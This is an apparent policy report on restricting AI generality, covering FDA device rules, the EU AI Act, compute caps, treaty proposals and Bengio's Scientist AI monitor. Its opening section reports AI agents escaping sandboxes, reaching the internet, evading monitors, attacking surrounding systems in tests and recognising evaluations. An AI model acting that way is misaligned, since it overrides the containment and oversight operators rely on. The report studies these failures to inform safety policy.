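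Sandboxes are supposed to contain AI agents whether or not the agents cooperate. The July agents escaped theirs through flaws that nobody knew about, much as Carlsmith's contractor Bob might get into a bank account that his employer believed was secure. After the September incident, OpenAI rebuilt its defences and set teams of agents to attack them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors. But METR and Redwood reported in October that an earlier review had found a weakness agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its product safeguards, but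 they had not verified the repairs.

Because containment alone failed, both companies have also tried to train models to stay within their task without being forced to. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considered the break-in as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its product safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

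The trend is good, but 3.1% of 1,800 is still about 56 scenarios. Good behaviour in a test also may not carry over to real work. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and Carlsmith has the same worry about systems that recognise a test. Although Astra had a perfect score, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

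### Do rivals wear the limits down?

The clearest evidence that competition erodes such limits comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed rules, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A firm in the two-firm game would be expected to reason the same way.

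Companies also have a financial reason to loosen restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and those customers want the functions that it restricts. A company that restricts its model also may not keep the ability scarce for long. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, sceptics of Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos argue that the company exaggerated the danger, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. The same facts also suggest that one company's caution delays wider access to an ability by only a few months.

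OpenAI's conduct is evidence for the opposite view. After the July break-in, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed a large training run until 28 August. It paused again for 11 days in September and resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also shelved a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for a time, while rivals kept selling theirs.

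OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, about seven weeks after news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that the new model has stricter limits on risky cybersecurity requests and costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. It is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI was working to let more verified specialists use its tools with fewer restrictions, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). Competition had therefore not stopped the company from tightening the rules for the public, though it planned to loosen them for paying defenders.

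Anthropic then held back as well, despite its February policy. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial when only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A delay of that length would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress by January.

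OpenAI's pauses fit the version of the two-firm game in which a firm suffers the harm from its own accidents. Its agents had attacked another company in public view, and a second break-in could have driven away customers and prompted regulators to act against it. Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain this way, and suggests that a company has some freedom to hold back even without a recent accident. In the same post, Amodei called for laws to control the pace of development, which is what a firm that feared being overtaken might do.

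All these delays were short, though, and none made a model less general. Both companies used the time to strengthen the sandboxes, monitors and training for systems they still intended to make more capable. Competition seems to allow restrictions that cause a few weeks' delay or inconvenience some customers, but neither company tested whether it could stay competitive with a less general model.

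## Rules tied to purpose: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Anthropic and OpenAI set the restrictions on Mythos and Astra themselves and can loosen them when they choose. Other scope limits are legally binding. In the United States, a company may market a medical device only for the use the regulator has reviewed. Many duties under the EU's AI Act depend on the purpose a system's maker declares.

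Such rules give makers a reason to keep a product narrow, but they don't restrict what the model inside it can do. They also work poorly for general assistants, because an assistant can regularly answer medical questions without its maker declaring a medical purpose.

### When software is a medical device

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intention mainly from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements. A program that measures heart rate is a fitness product if the maker sells it for planning workouts, but a medical device if the maker sells it for detecting an irregular heartbeat. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* acknowledges that developers can find it hard to tell whether their product counts as a device.

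Congress has exempted some software that advises doctors, if the doctor can check the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's final guidance of January 2026 keeps this test, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients, so OpenEvidence, which shows doctors the sources for its answers, fits it much more easily than an app that tells a patient how much insulin to inject.

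Most AI medical devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows before selling a device that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A device with no suitable predecessor needs a fuller review.

### Widening the use, and changing the software

Suppose a company has clearance for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and now wants it to flag tumours as well. The software may need only a little more training, but the company has to go back to the FDA, which reminds makers in its clearance letters that a major change in a device's intended use requires a new notification. The company must then provide evidence that the program can find tumours, and its old clearance doesn't count. Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness also require a new notification, even if the use stays the same.

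That second rule is awkward for machine learning, because developers often want to retrain their models. Congress therefore wrote "predetermined change control plans" into law in 2022. They work as follows:

1. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the stroke program on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. It sets out how it will make and test each change, including the results that the new version must achieve.
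3. It assesses the risks of the changes, and the FDA reviews the whole plan along with the device.
4. The maker can later make any change that fits the plan without another notification.

The FDA expects planned changes to keep a device within its intended use, so under such a plan the stroke program could get better at finding strokes but couldn't start looking for tumours. Of the existing rules discussed here, this comes closest to legally preventing a narrow product from gradually becoming a broad one. Only about a tenth of new AI clearances had such a plan by 2025, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

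The arrangement is harder to apply when another company controls the model. If a maker rents a language model over the internet, the supplier may update the model and change how the device behaves. The FDA has asked for comments on how makers should detect and evaluate such changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Until the FDA decides, makers have a good reason to prefer a model they can keep unchanged.

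### Has the FDA authorised a language model?

It is unclear whether any authorised device uses a general language model, because the government and one manufacturer disagree. UpDoc, a start-up in California, makes an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. Six months later, the company announced it as the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) compares that claim with the public record.

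In September 2026, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which produces text, images or similar material.

The app's design may explain the disagreement. Patients converse with a language model by voice or text. A fixed algorithm calculates insulin adjustments under a plan set by the patient's own doctor, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The FDA's decision summary calls the talking component a "Conversation Service", and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classifies the product as a drug dose calculator. The agency may therefore regard UpDoc as a calculator with a conversational interface, but this is a guess, since the spokesperson's statement didn't mention UpDoc.

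The FDA's public list of AI devices can't settle the question either. The FDA compiles it largely by searching for AI-related terms in device summaries, and warns that it is incomplete. In July 2025 the agency wrote that it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models. Such tags would have made this dispute easy to resolve.

On either account, the FDA had not authorised an open-ended medical assistant. If UpDoc counts as an authorised language model, it is the only one, and it doesn't decide the dose. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) interprets this narrow scope as a sign of where the agency is heading. Using a fixed algorithm to calculate the dose is a sensible safeguard, but a language model could still explain a correct dose badly or miss a symptom the patient mentions in passing.

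Companies are developing broader products. In March 2026 the FDA granted "breakthrough" status to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a vision-language model that drafts preliminary findings for a radiologist to review. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts the text of radiology reports, got the same status in June. A similar product from Harrison.ai got it in November, according to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Breakthrough status speeds up development and review, but doesn't permit a company to sell the device. The FDA has also admitted some generative products to its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

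### What the FDA proposed in August

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency states on its web page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Many companies had expected draft guidance.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting with full autonomy. The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause. A chatbot that explains what cholesterol is would be near the bottom of both axes, and a system that prescribes heart drugs by itself would be near the top of both.

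Neither axis measures generality. In Aguirre's terms, the FDA would be grading autonomy and stakes, so a narrow insulin controller could rank well above a broad reference tool. That seems right for protecting patients, since a wrong dose does the same harm whatever else the software can do.

A different concern for the FDA is that breadth makes a device hard to test. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency thinks generative devices are harder to confine to their intended use because they can accept open-ended questions and perform several tasks at once. Conversations can also change as they go on. A patient may start by asking what a drug does and end up being told to stop taking it. The agency is therefore considering testing whole conversations as well as single answers.

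Because nobody can test every possible input, the FDA is considering an approach modelled on the training of doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. Clinicians would then check it on real patient data, or let it run alongside ordinary care without affecting treatment. The second stage is essential because exam scores are a poor predictor of how medical models perform in realistic cases. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a regulatory consultant, notes that the agency has endorsed this trade-off before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

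The device maker would still be responsible for showing that the finished device is safe. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily file confidential information about its model, which device makers could refer to in their applications. But such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA would review a narrow product built on a general model without approving the general model.

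Binding rules may take years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and its main guidance later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency received more than 500 comments on its new discussion paper about generative AI devices, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied.

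### Health advice from general assistants

A patient who wants to know whether to take more insulin tonight could ask UpDoc, which answers using an algorithm that the FDA has reviewed, within limits her doctor has set. She could also ask a general chatbot, which may well answer even though no medical regulator has reviewed it. Its maker sells it for general use, such as writing, programming and planning holidays, so it has no medical purpose in law.

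Companies' products have moved closer to the legal definition of a medical device. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate section of its chatbot where users can connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI presents it as support for medical care and states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. A user with a worrying test result may not notice the distinction, but it matters in law because intended use depends heavily on what the maker claims.

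MedTech Dive reported in September that commercial chatbots fell outside the FDA's purview. It also cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models reported using them for mental health. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the AI ethics researcher William Agnew warned that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

Covington notes that the August paper doesn't explain which generative functions count as devices, the most important question for many developers. The FDA does ask whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive. If it decides that such disclaimers change little, companies that rely on them may have to seek clearance.

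Commenters disagree about what should happen next. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA not to apply the word "device" to tools that don't meet the legal definition. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wanted more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

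The Chamber has a point, because a regulator that reviewed every program capable of discussing medicine would have to review nearly every language model and most search engines. But the current approach is weakest for the most general products. The more uses a product has, the less any one of them looks like its purpose, so a company can add medical ability to an assistant without taking on a device maker's duties. If the same company sold that ability separately, as a diabetes app, it would probably need clearance.

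This gap is partly a choice. The FDA doesn't have to accept a disclaimer at face value, and a company that advertised its chatbot as a treatment for depression would be selling a medical device regardless of its terms of service.

### The AI Act's two tracks

The EU AI Act also relies on declared purpose, but adds separate duties for general-purpose models. Its first set of rules covers AI systems, meaning finished products. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. Systems for purposes such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets credit are "high-risk", and so are many medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and, before selling the system, check that it meets the Act's requirements.

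The second track covers general-purpose AI models. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer sells the model, so the developer can't avoid it by declaring a narrow purpose.

"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical guide. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb is that training computation equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about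 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^23).

That threshold is low by the standards of 2026. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, 10^23 operations take about 69,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $170,000. The draft guidelines set the threshold ten times lower, at 10^22. At a second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains. Developers of those models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

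The lower threshold is only an indication. Freshfields points out that a model below it may still be general-purpose if it is broad enough, and that a model above it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists models for transcription, enlarging images, weather forecasting and games among those that can fall outside the general-purpose category, whatever their size. GraphCast and AlphaFold would fall outside it on this basis.

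This treatment fits the argument about loss of control, since a weather model can't plan an escape however much computation was used to train it. It fits concerns about misuse less well. Evo 2 writes DNA sequences rather than ordinary language, so it probably also falls outside the general-purpose track, and the Act's high-risk list mostly covers decisions that affect people's rights and safety in everyday life. Few of the Act's duties might therefore apply to a biology model that could help someone design a virus.

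The line between narrow and general also remains vague. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) suggests that the Commission left it vague on purpose, to allow for changes in the technology, but notes that companies still have to decide whether their models are narrow or general.

### A transcription model that learns to answer questions

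Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model that turns speech into text, then sells it for taking minutes at meetings. The company has few duties under either track. The model is over the threshold and generates language, but the guidelines use almost exactly this example, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes their conclusion that a model which can only transcribe speech competently "is not actually a general-purpose AI model". Taking minutes also isn't a high-risk purpose.

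Customers then ask for more. They want to question the software about what people agreed in a meeting, and before long about anything else. The company trains the model on a broad collection of text, using another 3 × 10^22 FLOP, until it can answer open-ended questions reasonably well. The total is now 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, only 15% more than before, but the legal position is quite different. The model can do a wide range of tasks, so the company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. It must:

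- write technical documentation and keep it up to date for the authorities;
- give other companies the information they need to build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material it used for training.

The company doesn't have the systemic-risk duties, because its model used less than a fortieth of the computation that triggers them. It has the duties for both the model and the product because it puts its own model into its own product, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. The main added duty for the product is to make sure users can tell they are talking to an AI system.

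The company could instead offer the same feature by leaving its transcription model unchanged and sending each transcript to a chat model rented from a large developer. Its own model would stay narrow, and the large developer would have the duties for the chat model. Customers might not notice any difference between the two versions.

A customer could also change the software's purpose. Suppose a recruitment agency starts using it to ask questions about recordings of job interviews and rank the applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one legally becomes its provider, so the agency takes on the high-risk duties. The original company must supply information to help, unless it clearly ruled out such uses.

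| Version of the software | Duties for the model | Duties for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription only | None as a general-purpose model | Few, on the company |
| The company's own model also answers questions | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary, on the company | Telling users that it is AI, on the company |
| A rented chat model answers the questions | The same kinds of duty, on the chat model's developer | Telling users that it is AI, on the company |
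| A recruitment agency uses it to rank applicants | Unchanged | High-risk duties, on the agency |

The outcome is least certain if a second company buys the transcription model and adds the question answering. The guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. Here it takes 15%. But the Commission wrote that test for models that were already general, and the test is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality. This one plainly does, so the second company would probably become the provider. If the Commission applied the one-third figure strictly, nobody would have the duties for the model.

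### Do the rules reward staying narrow?

On paper, these rules reward companies for keeping their systems narrow. The transcription company avoids a set of duties because its model doesn't answer open-ended questions, and it loses that advantage as soon as the model becomes broad. The Act also exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they do only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories, even in an area such as recruitment.

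The cost of becoming general is modest, though, especially for a large company. If the documents and legal advice cost €300,000 a year, an invented figure, that would be 10% of revenue for a company with €3 million in sales and 0.001% for one with €30 billion. A large developer would hardly notice, while a small one might well rent a general model and leave the model duties to its supplier. Duties meant for general models could then strengthen the companies that make them, and customers would get more narrow products that run on general models. This is conjecture, but it follows from how the Act divides responsibility.

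The behaviour of the largest developers is better documented. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the leading companies have since released ever broader models. Meta declined to sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the duties, but it didn't make its models narrower in response to them. For these companies, the commercial value of generality outweighs the burden of compliance.

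The high-risk rules have had less chance to influence anyone. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Until then, the exemption for narrow procedural tasks doesn't reduce a company's obligations, because the duties it removes don't yet apply. For now, the main legal difference between narrow and general AI in the EU is therefore the set of duties for general-purpose models.

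On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had this power for only four months, so it is too early to judge from enforcement how strictly it will distinguish large specialised models from general ones, or whether the threat of fines changes what developers build.

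The United States has more evidence because its device rules have applied to AI for three decades. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) summarises a study of 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025. Of the 740 companies involved, 502 had only one authorised device. One would expect this if each new use requires its own evidence, but the study didn't test causes. Its lead author thinks most authorisations are in radiology partly because hospitals already had digital images in standard formats.

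Some companies have narrowed what their products claim to do, and sometimes what the products do, to avoid regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises medical technology companies, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers choose administrative work, or follow-up under established guidelines, and wait for the FDA to explain what it wants. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature in 2024 that gives wellness advice, and said the feature needed no prior review.

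## Proposals to forbid or cap systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable

The FDA asks for new evidence when a device gets a new use, and the EU adds duties when a model becomes general, but neither stops a company from building a general system. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to forbid such systems, or at least the most capable ones. Aguirre would restrict systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Two treaty plans would halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at practically everything) in every country. Bengio would keep AI general but give it no goals.

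### Aguirre's caps and liability rules

Aguirre wants to prohibit superintelligence and to hold back AGI until developers can show that it is safe. Regulators can't measure superintelligence directly, so he would have them measure computation instead. No more than 10^27 FLOP could go into producing any model output, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. When he proposed these caps in March 2025, no developer had trained a system with as much computation as the first cap allows. Companies would have to report their computation if it exceeded 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

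At the chip prices in the earlier EU example, 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.7 billion. The speed cap is very roughly the combined speed of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which were common when Aguirre was writing. A system running at that speed would take nearly four months to perform 10^27 operations.

Below the caps, the rules get stricter as a system becomes strong in more of the three properties.

| Tier | Kind of system | Before training | Before release |
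|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing limited risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
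| 4 | Above either cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. AlphaFold would be in tier 1. The leading agents of 2026 would probably be in tier 3, because Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone can easily get it to do long tasks without much supervision. His rules would therefore affect products already on sale. He also suggests putting an expert virology system in a higher tier than its narrowness alone would justify, which is sensible given the risk of misuse.

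Licensing takes years to set up, so Aguirre would start with liability. Developers of highly general, autonomous and capable systems would have to pay for any harm the systems cause, even if the developers had not been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation the caps allow.

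As in the two-firm game, a firm that bears the cost of its own accidents has a reason to stay narrow. But a firm can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $1 billion. Aguirre accepts that liability is unsuited to risks on this scale and wants licensing to be used for them instead.

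He would still allow a great deal, including highly skilled narrow systems, general models that answer questions but can't act, and autonomous assistants of modest ability.

### Two plans for a treaty

A company can avoid a national ban by moving abroad, so both treaty plans aim to cover the whole world. *A Narrow Path*, from the campaign group ControlAI, would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would use that time to build institutions that can survive geopolitical rivalry, and then to develop a science of AI that people can control. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own, with outright prohibitions instead of tiers and a single international body in charge of all frontier development. He supports it but thinks it would need even more political will.

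The other plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

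| Training computation | Approximate cost at the earlier chip prices | What happens above this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 | MIRI's treaty requires approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 FLOP | $170,000 | The EU normally treats a language model as general-purpose |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million | MIRI's treaty bans the training run |
| 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | The EU presumes systemic risk; Aguirre requires registration |
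| 10^27 FLOP | $1.7 billion | Aguirre bans the system |

Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and setting it too high could be disastrous. Some models in use in 2025 already exceeded the limit. They estimate that gpt-oss-120b, the open model that NVIDIA's researchers used to reach gold-medal standard in programming, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models but could not train new ones that large.

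The thresholds exempt small narrow systems only because training them takes little computation. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 took as much as 10^26 FLOP, AlphaFold would have taken only 10^21, a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts. Larger narrow systems would not be exempt. The transcription model in the EU example used 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so its developer would need the coalition's permission to train it, although it can only turn speech into text. Under Aguirre's plan, the developer could train it without telling anyone.

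MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because they can produce more capable systems with the same amount of computation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, instead recommends a conditional limit, under which developers could exceed a computation threshold with strict oversight.

### Bengio's general system without goals

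Bengio and colleagues call their alternative "Scientist AI", which has two parts. A world model produces theories that might explain what the system has observed and gives each a probability. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate how likely a given answer to a question is to be true. It carries nothing over from one question to the next and doesn't prefer one outcome to another, so it should have no reason to influence events.

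Scientist AI would also treat what people write as evidence that may be false, whereas an ordinary language model learns to imitate it. If a company claims that its drug is harmless, Scientist AI would estimate how likely the drug is to be harmless given that claim.

One planned use of Scientist AI is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent asks to delete some old backups. Scientist AI estimates a 90% probability that the agent is just tidying up, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.1%, and a 10% probability that the agent is hiding something, in which case the chance is 50%. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5.1%. If the operator's limit is 1%, the check blocks the deletion, even though the innocent explanation is much more likely.

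Bengio and colleagues also see a place for narrow agents, which a developer could make by training on limited data or by distilling a general model. They think narrowness might make the risk small enough to accept, though it wouldn't remove it entirely. Scientist AI could check these agents' actions too, but Bengio and colleagues insist that the checking system be at least as capable as the agent it checks. That requirement should be easier to meet for a system that only drives a car than for a frontier agent.

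The short-term plan is to build the checking system by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. Only the later version, trained from scratch, would avoid the tendencies that a model picks up by imitating people.

Scientist AI does not fit well into Aguirre's scheme. His liability rules favour passive systems, but a system counts as passive only if it would remain nearly unable to act after modest modification. Bengio and colleagues admit that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by questioning it repeatedly. They also expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its estimates would become more accurate, but Aguirre's cap would still limit how much it could use.

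### Would tools be enough?

In the chapter *Engineering the future* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre claims that people could get almost everything they want from AI without AGI. He argues that people have barely begun to use existing systems, and quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks models of GPT-4's size could support 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Aguirre also argues that better tools for researchers would speed up medical progress without the need for a data centre full of artificial scientists.

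Aguirre's "tools" include general assistants that people direct, which makes the claim much more plausible than it would be for narrow systems alone. For those, it would be wrong. Narrow systems predict protein structures and the weather very well, but doctors want answers to questions in free text, and buyers of household robots want machines that follow unfamiliar instructions. With general assistants included, people would mainly give up having AI work unsupervised.

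That could still be a large loss, because the work left to people would limit how much time even the best tools could save. Aguirre concedes that cures would take longer and calls this a real drawback, but he replies that humanity can build AGI later and can't undo a catastrophe. This is a good argument for waiting if the risk is substantial, though waiting wouldn't help people who die of a disease in the meantime.

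### RAND's two worlds

The most detailed estimate of what a ban might cost comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It compares a "Tool World", where narrow AI systems assist people, with an "Agent World", where AI can do any human job by itself, and models both from 2025 to 2045.

In both worlds, output depends on physical capital K, technology A and labour L:

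Y = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

In Tool World, L includes only people. In Agent World, it also includes AI agents, each doing the work of one to ten people. Doubling L raises output by about 57% if nothing else changes, because 2^0.65 is about 1.57. The number of agents grows as the economy buys more computing hardware, and starting in some year between 2026 and 2030, it can grow faster as computing gets cheaper.

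In Sytsma's model, technology improves through research, and each discovery makes the next one harder. AI tools raise a human researcher's output by 10% to 90%, while an autonomous AI researcher does the work of 1 to 20 people. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
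| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045, relative to no AI | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of this gap. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy is only about 1.7 times as large, since (1.046 / 1.02)^20 ≈ 1.65. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows faster.

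Tool World's gain of 3% over 20 years is largely a result of how the model treats tools, which makes it a weaker argument against Aguirre than it looks. In the model, tools raise output only by speeding up research, and researchers are about 0.5% of the population at the start. A program that halves the time an accountant needs for a job adds nothing to output. The model also assumes that agents can fully replace workers, do what people want and cause no unrest. Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes rather than forecasts.

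The study can't show how much of the gain comes from generality, because Agent World's systems are both more general and more autonomous than Tool World's. Scientist AI, which is general but doesn't act, belongs in neither world. Moderate use of agents may bring little benefit. In the runs with the fastest growth, agents eventually made up at least 90% of the research workforce.

Sytsma also calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years' output to make up for its slower growth until 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. If a catastrophe would cost 100 years' output (an invented figure), choosing tools would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of catastrophe by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. If Agent World's faster growth continued after 2045, the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 2.4 and 7.7 years' output.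 A ban could therefore be a reasonable choice for someone who takes the risk seriously, even if it cost a great deal.

### Counting computation instead of breadth

Critics of the caps object that computing power is a poor measure of generality. A weather model can use a lot of computation and stay narrow, while a small specialised model such as Nano-CC can beat a much larger general one. Aguirre largely agrees, calling computation a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He defends the caps because regulators can verify them, and relies on his tiers and liability rules to address generality.

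A fixed cap also weakens as training methods improve. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, after five years a training run of about 10^25 FLOP would achieve what had taken 10^27 at the start (2.5^5 is about 98). Regulators would have to cut the cap about a hundredfold to hold capability at the same level, and the cost of reaching that level would fall from $1.7 billion to about $17 million. Many more companies could afford it, so regulators would have to monitor many more of them.

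Aguirre answers that an international agency could keep lowering the cap, and that even a temporary limit gives more time. Restricting research, as MIRI's treaty would, addresses the cause more directly, but it means policing what scientists study and publish, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

### Splitting a system into parts

A company might try to evade a cap by training several models separately and connecting them. Aguirre's accounting rules address this by counting all the computation that could have affected an output, including the training of every model involved. If a company connects six models that each took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the total is 1.2 × 10^27 and the system is over the cap. The total for a distilled or fine-tuned model also includes the computation used to train the model it was derived from.

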